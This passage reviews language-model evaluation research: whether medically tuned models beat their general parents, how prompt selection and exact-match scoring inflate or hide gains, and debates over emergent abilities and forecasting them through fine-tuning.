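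For each model, the researchers tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of worked examples, and kept the one that did best on a set of practice questions. To test whether the difference between a medical model and its parent could be due to chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. They counted a win for the medical model only if the middle 95% of those differences lay entirely above zero, and a loss only if it lay entirely below.

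Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the task itself, using low-rank adapters, and compared them again. The table shows the percentage of cases with each result, where a case is one pair of models on one set of questions:

| Test | Medical model won | Tie | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, no examples | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Exam questions, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
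| Hospital notes, no examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Hospital notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Exam questions, both fine-tuned | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Hospital notes, both fine-tuned | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

With prompting alone, the medical models lost to the general models they came from more often than they beat them in all four tests. On exam questions, only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without examples, and its scores were fairly low.

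Many of the losses came from the format of the answers. The marking program required an exact match, and some medical models refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. The researchers therefore reran the tests and allowed the models to output only the letter of an option. On exam questions with three examples, the medical models' losses fell from 38.2% to 14.6% of cases, but their wins stayed about the same, at 11.2%. Their training had apparently made some of them worse at answering in the required format, without adding much medical knowledge that the exams could detect.

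Clinical-Camel-70B's advantage over its parent, Llama-2-70B, may come from answering questions in the right form rather than from greater medical ability. Without examples in the prompt, it beat Llama-2-70B on seven of eight sets of questions about hospital notes and tied on the other. But Clinical-Camel had trained on conversations, while Llama-2-70B had no instruction tuning and may not have responded to the questions properly. Only three of the sets had notes short enough to leave room for examples. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel lost on two of these sets and tied on the third. This supports the explanation but is not conclusive, because the other five sets could not be tested this way.

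### Why a shared prompt favours the tuned model

Developers who release a medical model often choose a prompt that suits it and give the same prompt to the general model it came from. This favours the medical model, because models differ in which prompts suit them. Suppose two models are equally able, and the accuracy of each is normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 110 independent prompts for the first model will score about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 points, above its average. If the two models' scores across prompts are unrelated, the same prompt will on average give the second model only its average score, so the first will seem about 5 points better. In practice, the advantage from choosing the prompt this way is probably smaller, since many of the 110 prompts share a format or a set of examples.

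Jeong and colleagues measured the effect by choosing the prompt to suit only the medical model. On exam questions with three examples, Clinical-Camel went from winning none of its comparisons with its parent model and losing 36.4% to winning 54.5% and losing none. The differences between prompts can be trivial. On one exam, the best prompts for the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer", apart from the choice of examples.

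When the researchers also counted every difference in score as a win or a loss, the medical models' share of wins on exam questions asked without examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Part of that rise comes from eliminating ties, since two equally good models would then each win about half the time. The excess over half is harder to explain without the unfair prompt.

Fine-tuning both models on the task avoids most of this problem, because each learns the answer format from the training examples. In this test, the medical models never scored lower than the general models on exam questions, but they scored only 1.6 points higher on average. Training on medical text therefore seems to have added a little knowledge, or at least made the exams easier to learn. It made almost no difference on hospital notes, where both models in each pair did well after fine-tuning.

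One likely reason for the small gains is that the general models had already been trained on much of the same material, since public collections of training text often include PubMed. The results cover only questions with fixed answers and models released by 2024, so they leave open whether better medical training could produce larger gains.

### Comparisons from 2026

More recent medical models have done better against the general models they came from. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and ranked the models by a weighted average of how often each one beat the others. On tasks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it came from. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 0.378, compared with 0.321 for its general counterpart.

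Every model got the same prompt for a given task. The researchers usually took the prompt from the task's original developers, so it wasn't chosen to suit the medical models, though it may still have suited some models better than others. Their marking program had rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, especially from small and medically tuned models, so they rewrote it to accept an option's letter, its text or both. This makes it less likely that the gains reflect only better formatting.

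Results for the other medical models were mixed. AntAngelMed scored 0.035 higher than its parent according to the paper's text, but only 0.002 higher according to one of its tables. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its parent, Qwen3 235B, on tasks with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603), but well above it on open-ended tasks, which other language models graded (0.568 against 0.516).

*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's own tests of MedGemma. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.1% on MedQA, against 52.4% for the general model it came from, but it had trained on other MedQA questions. On the text questions in MedXpertQA, a harder exam that was not in its training, the gain was only 2.6 points, from 11.6% to 14.2%. Practice on similar questions may therefore explain much of the MedQA gain, although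 a harder exam would probably show a smaller gain anyway. The larger MedGemma model's scores are less useful for this comparison because Google lists extra computation at answering time for MedGemma but not for the general model.

The strongest general models still lead overall. In Warner and colleagues' ranking on tasks with checkable answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 0.663 and GPT-5.1 second with 0.640, ahead of every medical model. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models other than MedGemma 27B did no better than several general ones. The paper notes that the models also differed in age, design and scale, so the result is not evidence that medical fine-tuning fails.

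In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and outperformed nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. It was much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at writing management plans, scoring 81.7% against 96.2%. A moderately sized medical model can come close to a much larger general one on some tasks, which matters to hospitals that want to run a model on their own computers.

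*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial tools that help doctors make clinical decisions. In the version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% of exam questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

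The general models' exam scores may be inflated, because their training data could have included the questions and answers. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the researchers responded to reviewers by adding 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Physicians who did not know which system had written each answer also preferred the general models. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, while the researchers stood by the study.

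A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence above the general models, but Spichak notes that the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither study compares a tuned model with the general model it came from, so the results can help a doctor choose a product but provide little evidence of what tuning adds.

### Where tuning clearly helps, and what it can damage

MedGemma's largest gains were on medical images. The 4-billion-parameter model correctly classified 69.8% of tissue samples, compared with 37.1% for its parent, and 64.9% of retinal photographs, compared with 14.4%. Google's much larger general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly classified 27.7% of the retinal photographs. Google had tuned the part of MedGemma that processes images on millions of medical images with accompanying text, including examples from the same collections as these two tests.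 Given the amount of training and the stronger general model's poor results, it is more likely that MedGemma learned new skills than that tuning revealed latent ones.

Fine-tuning also helps when a task depends on private rules, which a general model can't have learned from public text. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* fine-tuned MacBERT, which has only 0.1 billion parameters, to sort patients' requests into one hospital's own categories. It outperformed both the general model Qwen2.5-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II, neither of which had been trained on the hospital's data. HuatuoGPT-II had far more medical knowledge, but the task depended on the hospital's administrative rules. However, the larger models received no worked examples, so a prompt that explained the rules might have narrowed the gap.

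Jeong and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to 2021 in which further training on texts from the relevant field also made models better at predicting legal judgments, detecting claims in blog posts and recognising names in German novels. Such training may add less now, because later general models on the scale of GPT-4 were trained on far more text from every field.

Tuning can also lower scores on tasks it was not meant to affect. Warner and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of the Ministral models did worse on almost all the medical tasks than the versions tuned only to follow instructions. A version of Qwen3 with added image processing did worse on medical text than the text-only model.

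A specialised model may score lower than the general model it came from and still have the knowledge being tested. With five worked examples, GPT-4-base scored 86.1% on MedQA, while GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further as an assistant, scored 81.4%. GPT-4 later reached 90.2% with the Medprompt prompting method, so it probably still had most of the medical knowledge that GPT-4-base had shown.

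## Abilities that appear only in larger models, and the objection from scoring

On many tasks, small language models do no better than guessing, while larger models of the same design do well. The scores alone don't show whether the small models lack the ability or have part of it. Wei, Tay and colleagues surveyed the best-known examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in performance came from how researchers scored the answers.

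### The 2022 survey

Wei, Tay and colleagues identified emergent abilities from graphs of score against model size. They counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some size and then rose well above chance in larger models. A steady rise doesn't count, because extending the line from smaller models would have predicted the larger models' scores.

They gathered published results rather than training new models. The results covered several model families, each a single basic design built in different sizes, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Many of the tests came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Two of them sorted 210 of these tasks by hand, according to whether scores rose steadily, jumped, or stayed at the level of guessing for every model. Forty tasks fitted none of these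 groups, some because they had too few questions.

Arithmetic is one of the clearest cases. The test consisted of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with two worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters got almost nothing right, but the 13-billion-parameter model did far better. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to make the same jump. Among the GPT-3 models, only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, could add four- or five-digit numbers.

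Another case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word, such as "bank", has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected the cause was that the model reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters, so the earlier failures were poor evidence of what that design could do.

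The thresholds are approximate. PaLM had no version between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so its threshold for Word in Context could lie anywhere in that range. Factors other than size also matter. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although they had more parameters and were trained with more computation. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, with more computer code and more languages.

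### Methods that help only above a certain size

The survey also lists prompting and tuning methods that help large models but have no effect on small ones, or make them worse. These cases are relevant to latent ability because researchers use the same methods to bring it out. If a method fails on a small model, the model may lack the ability, or it may lack some other skill that the method depends on.

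The survey puts the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting at about 100 billion parameters. Some of the evidence comes from the earlier study by Wei, Wang and colleagues, who gave every model the same eight worked examples. The percentages of GSM8K mathematics problems that LaMDA and PaLM solved were:

| Model and number of parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
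| LaMDA, 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM's score had already tripled at 62 billion parameters, so the threshold of 100 billion is only rough. It also depends on the problems. On the study's four other sets of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM did slightly better with a chain of thought than without one. Its largest gain, from 26.2% to 30.5%, was on MAWPS, which includes many one-step problems.

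Wei, Wang and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Even the 62-billion-parameter PaLM made some basic mistakes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, whereas the largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. In a sample of 45 of the smaller model's errors, 20 were misunderstandings of this kind and 18 came from leaving out a step. The largest PaLM avoided many of these errors. This suggests that the smaller model lacked some of the skills the problems needed, or at least that eight examples were not enough to bring them out.

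Scoring explains part of the small models' poor results. Their outputs often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the scoring program could read. The effect appears on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions where guessing gets about 20%. The smallest LaMDA scored 23.5% when it answered directly but only 8.3% with chain-of-thought prompting. Guessing on every question would be very unlikely to produce a score so far below 20%, but a score this low would be expected if the model failed to name any option on more than half the questions.

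The survey's threshold for instruction tuning comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). They tuned base versions of LaMDA in five sizes on about 40 tasks and tested them on types of task left out of the tuning. Tuning raised the scores of the 68-billion and 137-billion-parameter models but lowered those of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. One explanation they offer is that learning the tasks used up a small model's entire capacity, while a large model had room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

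*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reports a different result for T5, another Google model. Tuning on a similar mixture of tasks improved T5's performance on new types of task at 11 billion parameters and even at 3 billion. The larger version matched or beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on nine of 11 sets of questions.

Sanh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. T5 had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, which may be better preparation for tuning than predicting the next token. Their prompts were also more varied. One is written from the point of view of an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions are duplicates and can be merged. Sanh and colleagues did not test which difference mattered. Either way, the threshold applied only to one method of instruction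 tuning, although it had seemed general.

Google's later results suggest the same conclusion. PaLM, like LaMDA, processes text from left to right, yet in the Med-PaLM study instruction tuning helped even the 8-billion-parameter version on MedQA. The comparison isn't exact, because the tuning mixture was far larger by then and may have included other exam questions. MedQA may therefore not have been a new type of task for the model.

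Fine-tuning on the task can lower a threshold much further. In another case from the survey, researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition. Writing out the steps helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, whereas GPT-3 needed 13 billion to do three-digit sums from a prompt. But the fine-tuning probably taught the small models much about addition, so their success doesn't show that they could add before it.

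### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary of the survey for a wider audience, stated that no model improved smoothly on tasks such as arithmetic and Word in Context. Wei, Tay and colleagues were more cautious in the survey itself, warning that exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, can make a series of small improvements look like a jump.

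Schaeffer and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this effect. They start from the common finding that a model's loss falls steadily as the model gets larger. For illustration, they suppose that a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of

(N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that a larger model has a lower loss. If α is −1/3, for example, a model eight times as large has half the loss. Since the loss is −log p, the probability of the right token is

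p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As the model grows, p rises smoothly towards 1.

Suppose the right answer has L tokens and the marking program requires all of them. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, its chance of a mark is about

p^L

A more lenient score is the token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the answer has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens, which on average is about

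L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two scores are:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance of an exact match | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the model gets over one more token right on average, but its exact-match score rises only from 0.1% to 3%. When p then rises to 0.9, the exact-match score rises to 59%. Progress looks steadier when measured by edit distance, which falls by 1.25 in the first step and by 2 in the second.

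A short test makes the jump look sharper still. On 100 questions, the weakest of these four models would score zero about nine times out of ten, so it would seem to have no ability. The model would need about 10,000 questions to get ten right on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. For instance, one forgotten carry in a sum can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster this way, the model usually gets more whole answers right than p^L predicts, and the jump is less sharp.

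Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, because the answer may be a single token. A model gets a mark if it assigns the highest probability to the right option. With two options, raising that probability from 30% to 49% gains nothing, but a further rise to 51% gains the full mark. The Brier score changes gradually instead. For two options, it is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, and lower is better. The first rise reduces it from 0.49 to 0.26, and the second only to 0.24.

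### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four models from the GPT-3 family with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump, but edit-distance scores for the same outputs improved steadily with model size. They then added more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. As answers got longer, accuracy fell at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

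This is good evidence that the small models had some ability that an ordinary test was too short to detect. It is weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly, because the researchers had no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. That range includes the 13-billion-parameter model that first managed three-digit sums in the survey.

Edit distance also gives credit for skills other than correct addition. The sum of 4,321 and 2,345 is 6,666, and a model that writes 6,000 has one digit right, although it may have added only the thousands. Part of the steady improvement could therefore come from learning to estimate the size of the answer.

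The researchers next examined BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. To find jumps, they divided the full range of a model family's scores by the typical difference between one size and the next. Scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 give a value of 60, while scores of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 give only 4. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics showed signs of a jump by this measure. Over 92% of the emergent cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand used either exact match or multiple-choice grading.

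If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause, which would make the 92% less striking. The researchers therefore rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score on tasks where it had shown a jump under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared. They add that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations, so a few may look like jumps by chance.

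For the last test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image-processing models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. Small networks that compress and reconstruct pictures improved steadily with size when the researchers measured average error, but showed a jump when they counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off. Networks that read handwritten digits also showed a jump when the score required a whole set of digits to be right. A network that reads 80% of single digits correctly will get ten in a row right only 11% of the time, compared with 90% for a network that reads 99% correctly.

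The image experiments show that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the models, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities and that their argument concerns only some of the reported cases. They could not run PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so they did not test PaLM's jump on Word in Context.

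### Why a smoother score may not settle the question

Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is hardly more useful than an answer that is further off. Any rule for partial credit is also somewhat arbitrary. For example, 37 and 28 score the same by edit distance because each has one wrong digit, even though 28 is ten times further from 38.

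Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply around one metre. Many real tasks are like the hurdle because they require a long series of correct steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake from 12% to 82%. The sharp rise comes from the task itself, and a user would notice it whichever metric researchers used.

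A smooth score would still be useful if researchers could use it to predict the jump, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Researchers could apply the formula p^L by measuring p in small models, extending the trend to a larger one and raising the result to the power L. However, a small error in p becomes a large error in the forecast. If they forecast 95% accuracy per step on a 20-step task, they will predict a success rate of 36%, but if the true accuracy is 97%, the success rate will be 54%. Windows on Theory adds that people may not know how to divide a task into steps before a model has solved it.

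The survey's checks give some support to each side. Wei, Tay and colleagues measured LaMDA's loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where ordinary scores jump as models grow. On all six, the loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were close to guessing. Those models were therefore changing in ways the ordinary scores did not show, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But on a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss began to improve much faster at about the size where the ordinary score jumped.

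The jumps also remained on three tasks when Wei, Tay and colleagues used metrics that give partial credit. But some of these metrics can produce jumps themselves. BLEU, for example, counts runs of up to four words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a three-word answer can match the reference perfectly and still score zero, because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU and a related metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. This weakens the survey's evidence that the jumps are real.

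The multiple-choice tasks are harder for Schaeffer and colleagues to explain. Wei, Tay and colleagues examined three of them and found that as models grew, the loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right one, which they attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The losses on the right and wrong options separated only beyond a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially at the same point.

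A smooth improvement in average loss or Brier score may mean only that larger models are less overconfident. Suppose one model answers two-option questions by giving the right option a probability of 99% half the time and 1% the other half, while a second model always gives both options 50%. Neither can identify the right option, but the second has a much lower average loss (0.69 against 2.31) and a better Brier score (0.25 against 0.49). To show that small models were already learning the task, researchers would need to check whether the right option became more probable relative to the wrong ones as models grew.

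The types of task that showed jumps are also hard to explain by exact-match scoring alone. If long answers were the main cause, jumps should be especially common in arithmetic, but Wei, Tay and colleagues found that a relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks in BIG-Bench were emergent, and saw no clear pattern overall. Later experiments found sudden changes under continuous scores too, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

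### The same problem in comparisons before and after tuning

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to a single model before and after fine-tuning. If tuning raises the chance of getting each token right from 50% to 90%, the exact-match score on five-token answers rises from 3% to 59%. The tuned model is better, but the untuned model was already getting half the tokens right, on average, when it scored 3%.

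The answer format that a marking program requires can exaggerate the gain even more. Suppose a base model knows the answers to 60% of the questions but uses the required format only 2% of the time. If knowing the answer and using the format are independent, the model scores 60% × 2%, or 1.2%. After tuning, it uses the format 98% of the time and scores 58.8%. The score has risen by more than 57 points, although the model has learned no new answers.

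Whether a model appears to know a fact can also depend on the form of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) traced when, during its original training, a model became able to answer different kinds of questions about facts. It could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000 and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it couldn't answer negated multiple-choice questions until 868,000. Someone who tested the model halfway through training with only negated questions might have concluded that it didn't know the facts.

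Tuned models can be just as sensitive. Sanh and colleagues tested their 11-billion-parameter model on HellaSwag, in which a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. The median score was 33.65% when the prompts contained instructions and 57.93% when the researchers removed them and simply presented the passage. This 24-point change, with no training in between, is as large as many gains that researchers attribute to tuning.

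One way to reduce the problem is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, instead of scoring what it writes. A base model then can't lose marks by continuing with another question. But Wei, Bosma and colleagues point out that a model may divide its probability among several answers that mean the same thing. If it gives "yes" 20%, "correct" 15% and "it does" 10%, but "no" 25%, this method will choose "no", although answers that mean yes total 45%. They therefore listed the permitted answers in the prompts for their tuned model.

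A score close to guessing is still ambiguous under this method, since a model that always prefers the first option may know many of the answers. A score far below guessing on a multiple-choice test is easier to interpret because it usually means that the model isn't giving usable answers, as with the smallest LaMDA on AQuA. Researchers should read some of the model's outputs before concluding that it lacks the ability.

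Researchers can also give every model the same practice before comparing them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines what happens when developers use knowledge of a test's tasks in training, without using the test questions themselves. Newer models seemed to score higher than older ones with the same amount of computation. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related data, the newer models' advantage disappeared, which suggests that it had come from better preparation for the tests.

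Most of the jumps also disappeared, including some that the choice of metric could not explain. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, accuracy began to rise at much smaller model sizes than before. Many small models whose answers had looked like guesses could therefore answer some of the questions after a little practice on the task. The models may already have contained the answers, with the practice teaching them how to respond to multiple-choice questions, but the practice could also have taught them part of what the test measures. Showing that the ability was latent would require evidence that the practice was too small, or too different in content, to have taught it.

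## Experiments that test whether the jumps are real

If scoring rules alone produced the jumps, a gradual measure should show small models improving steadily on every task. Researchers have since tested this by following models throughout training, which gives many more points of comparison than a few finished models of different sizes.

### Comparing models by loss instead of size

A small model trained on a lot of text can learn more than a large one trained on less, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss rather than by size. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p over the text a base model learns to predict.

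"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese and tested at checkpoints (saved copies) about every 43 billion tokens. It also includes 28 smaller models trained from scratch. All the models had the same design and learned from the same text. Models with the same loss got about the same score on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size. A small model could match a larger one, but it needed more text to reach the same loss.

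On eight of the 12 sets, including trivia, reading comprehension, and working out whom a pronoun refers to, scores improved steadily from the beginning of training. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of 11%. Those four were MMLU, a similar collection of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the GSM8K mathematics problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

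This would explain why abilities seem to depend on size. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that even an enormous model would have, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears only below a loss of η, it appears only in models with at least

N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Training on more text lowers the loss and so moves this threshold to smaller models.

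Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to the score of a model that gives all four options 25% on every question. They don't count this as progress, because a model can reach that score just by becoming less overconfident.

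They make the same objection to the test in which Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers and saw the jumps disappear. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA did better on those tasks than a model that spreads its probability evenly. The calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, but it weakens one of their best pieces of evidence.

A critic could still object on several grounds. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curves bend rather than jump. The original objection still applies to both mathematics sets, because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match. The bend on the exams could also mark the point where models learn to answer with a letter, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice on the task makes MMLU scores rise in much smaller models. But scores on the reading test RACE, which uses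 a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. The format is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the exams may simply be harder.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The figure of 2.2 applies only to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Loss also becomes a worse guide to ability when the training text changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey updated in 2026, describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training two versions of Llama 2 7B, one on Basque text alone and the other on a mixture with 20% English.

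The two versions became equally good at predicting Basque. On multiple-choice questions, however, the version trained with some English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar gain. Elhady and colleagues then gave both versions puzzles without natural language, such as picking the largest number in a list, which a model could solve only by working out the task from examples. The Basque-only version lost almost all of this ability within 2,000 steps, while the version with some English kept more than 94% of it.

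The Basque-only version therefore seems to have learned as much Basque as the other but lost the ability to use it in a few-shot test. Its low score was poor evidence of how much Basque it had learned, although its loss, a continuous measure, had not revealed a problem.

Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that learning from examples in the prompt accounts for most emergent abilities. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of them. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which depends on knowing how English sentences work. Lu and colleagues concluded that memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples explain the apparent abilities, and that instruction tuning does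 not produce real reasoning.

Lu and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that those models needed examples, but weaker evidence that they lacked the abilities, because a few examples change no parameters and contain little information. If a model can add four-digit numbers after seeing two sums, it almost certainly had most of what addition requires before it saw them. The result could equally mean that the models had latent abilities, which the examples brought out.

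Berti and colleagues question whether the conclusion about reasoning applies to later models such as OpenAI's o3, which correctly answered 87.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, whereas Lu and colleagues studied instruction tuning.

### Fine-tuning moves the jump to weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested whether fine-tuning could help models that were still doing no better than guessing. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday life) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With few-shot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints got less than 3% right on GSM8K and did no better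 than guessing on the other tasks. The larger models did clearly better by the end of their training.

After fine-tuning, scores began to rise at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models. The more examples the researchers used, the further the starting point moved. The shape of the curve stayed the same, with a flat part followed by a rise. Snell and colleagues describe it as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

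where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the rise begins, A is its steepness and B is the score before it. They found that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, roughly as

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants that differ between tasks. Suppose they are 0.005, 2 and 1.8. The rise then begins at a loss of 2.04 with 1,000 examples, 1.91 with 100 and 1.81 with five, so a model needs to be stronger to show the ability with fewer examples.

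The last step is to forecast the loss at which future models should start to succeed from a prompt alone. The researchers treat a prompt with five worked examples as if it were fine-tuning on five examples. They fine-tune weak models on sets of different sizes, usually down to a few hundred examples, fit the curve, and extend it to five examples (D = 5).

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints only, and used the larger models to check the result. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. In the table, "computation ahead" compares the first model to show the ability with the strongest model in the earliest successful forecast:

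| Task | Error in the forecast loss | Computation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

They counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 0.1. That is fairly generous, since the losses they list for the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 models differ by 0.1. Most of the errors in the table are well below 0.1.

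The forecasts were also sensitive to the data used to make them. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. The researchers had drawn two random samples of training examples at each size, and the error on the same task was 1.557 using only the first sample and 0.035 using only the second. Someone making a real forecast would have no larger models to check it against, and might not know whether it was accurate.

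Snell and colleagues made one such forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again made scores start to rise in weaker models. From the curve, the researchers estimated the few-shot threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range, from 225 to 830 billion. No Llama 2 model of that size existed to test the forecast.

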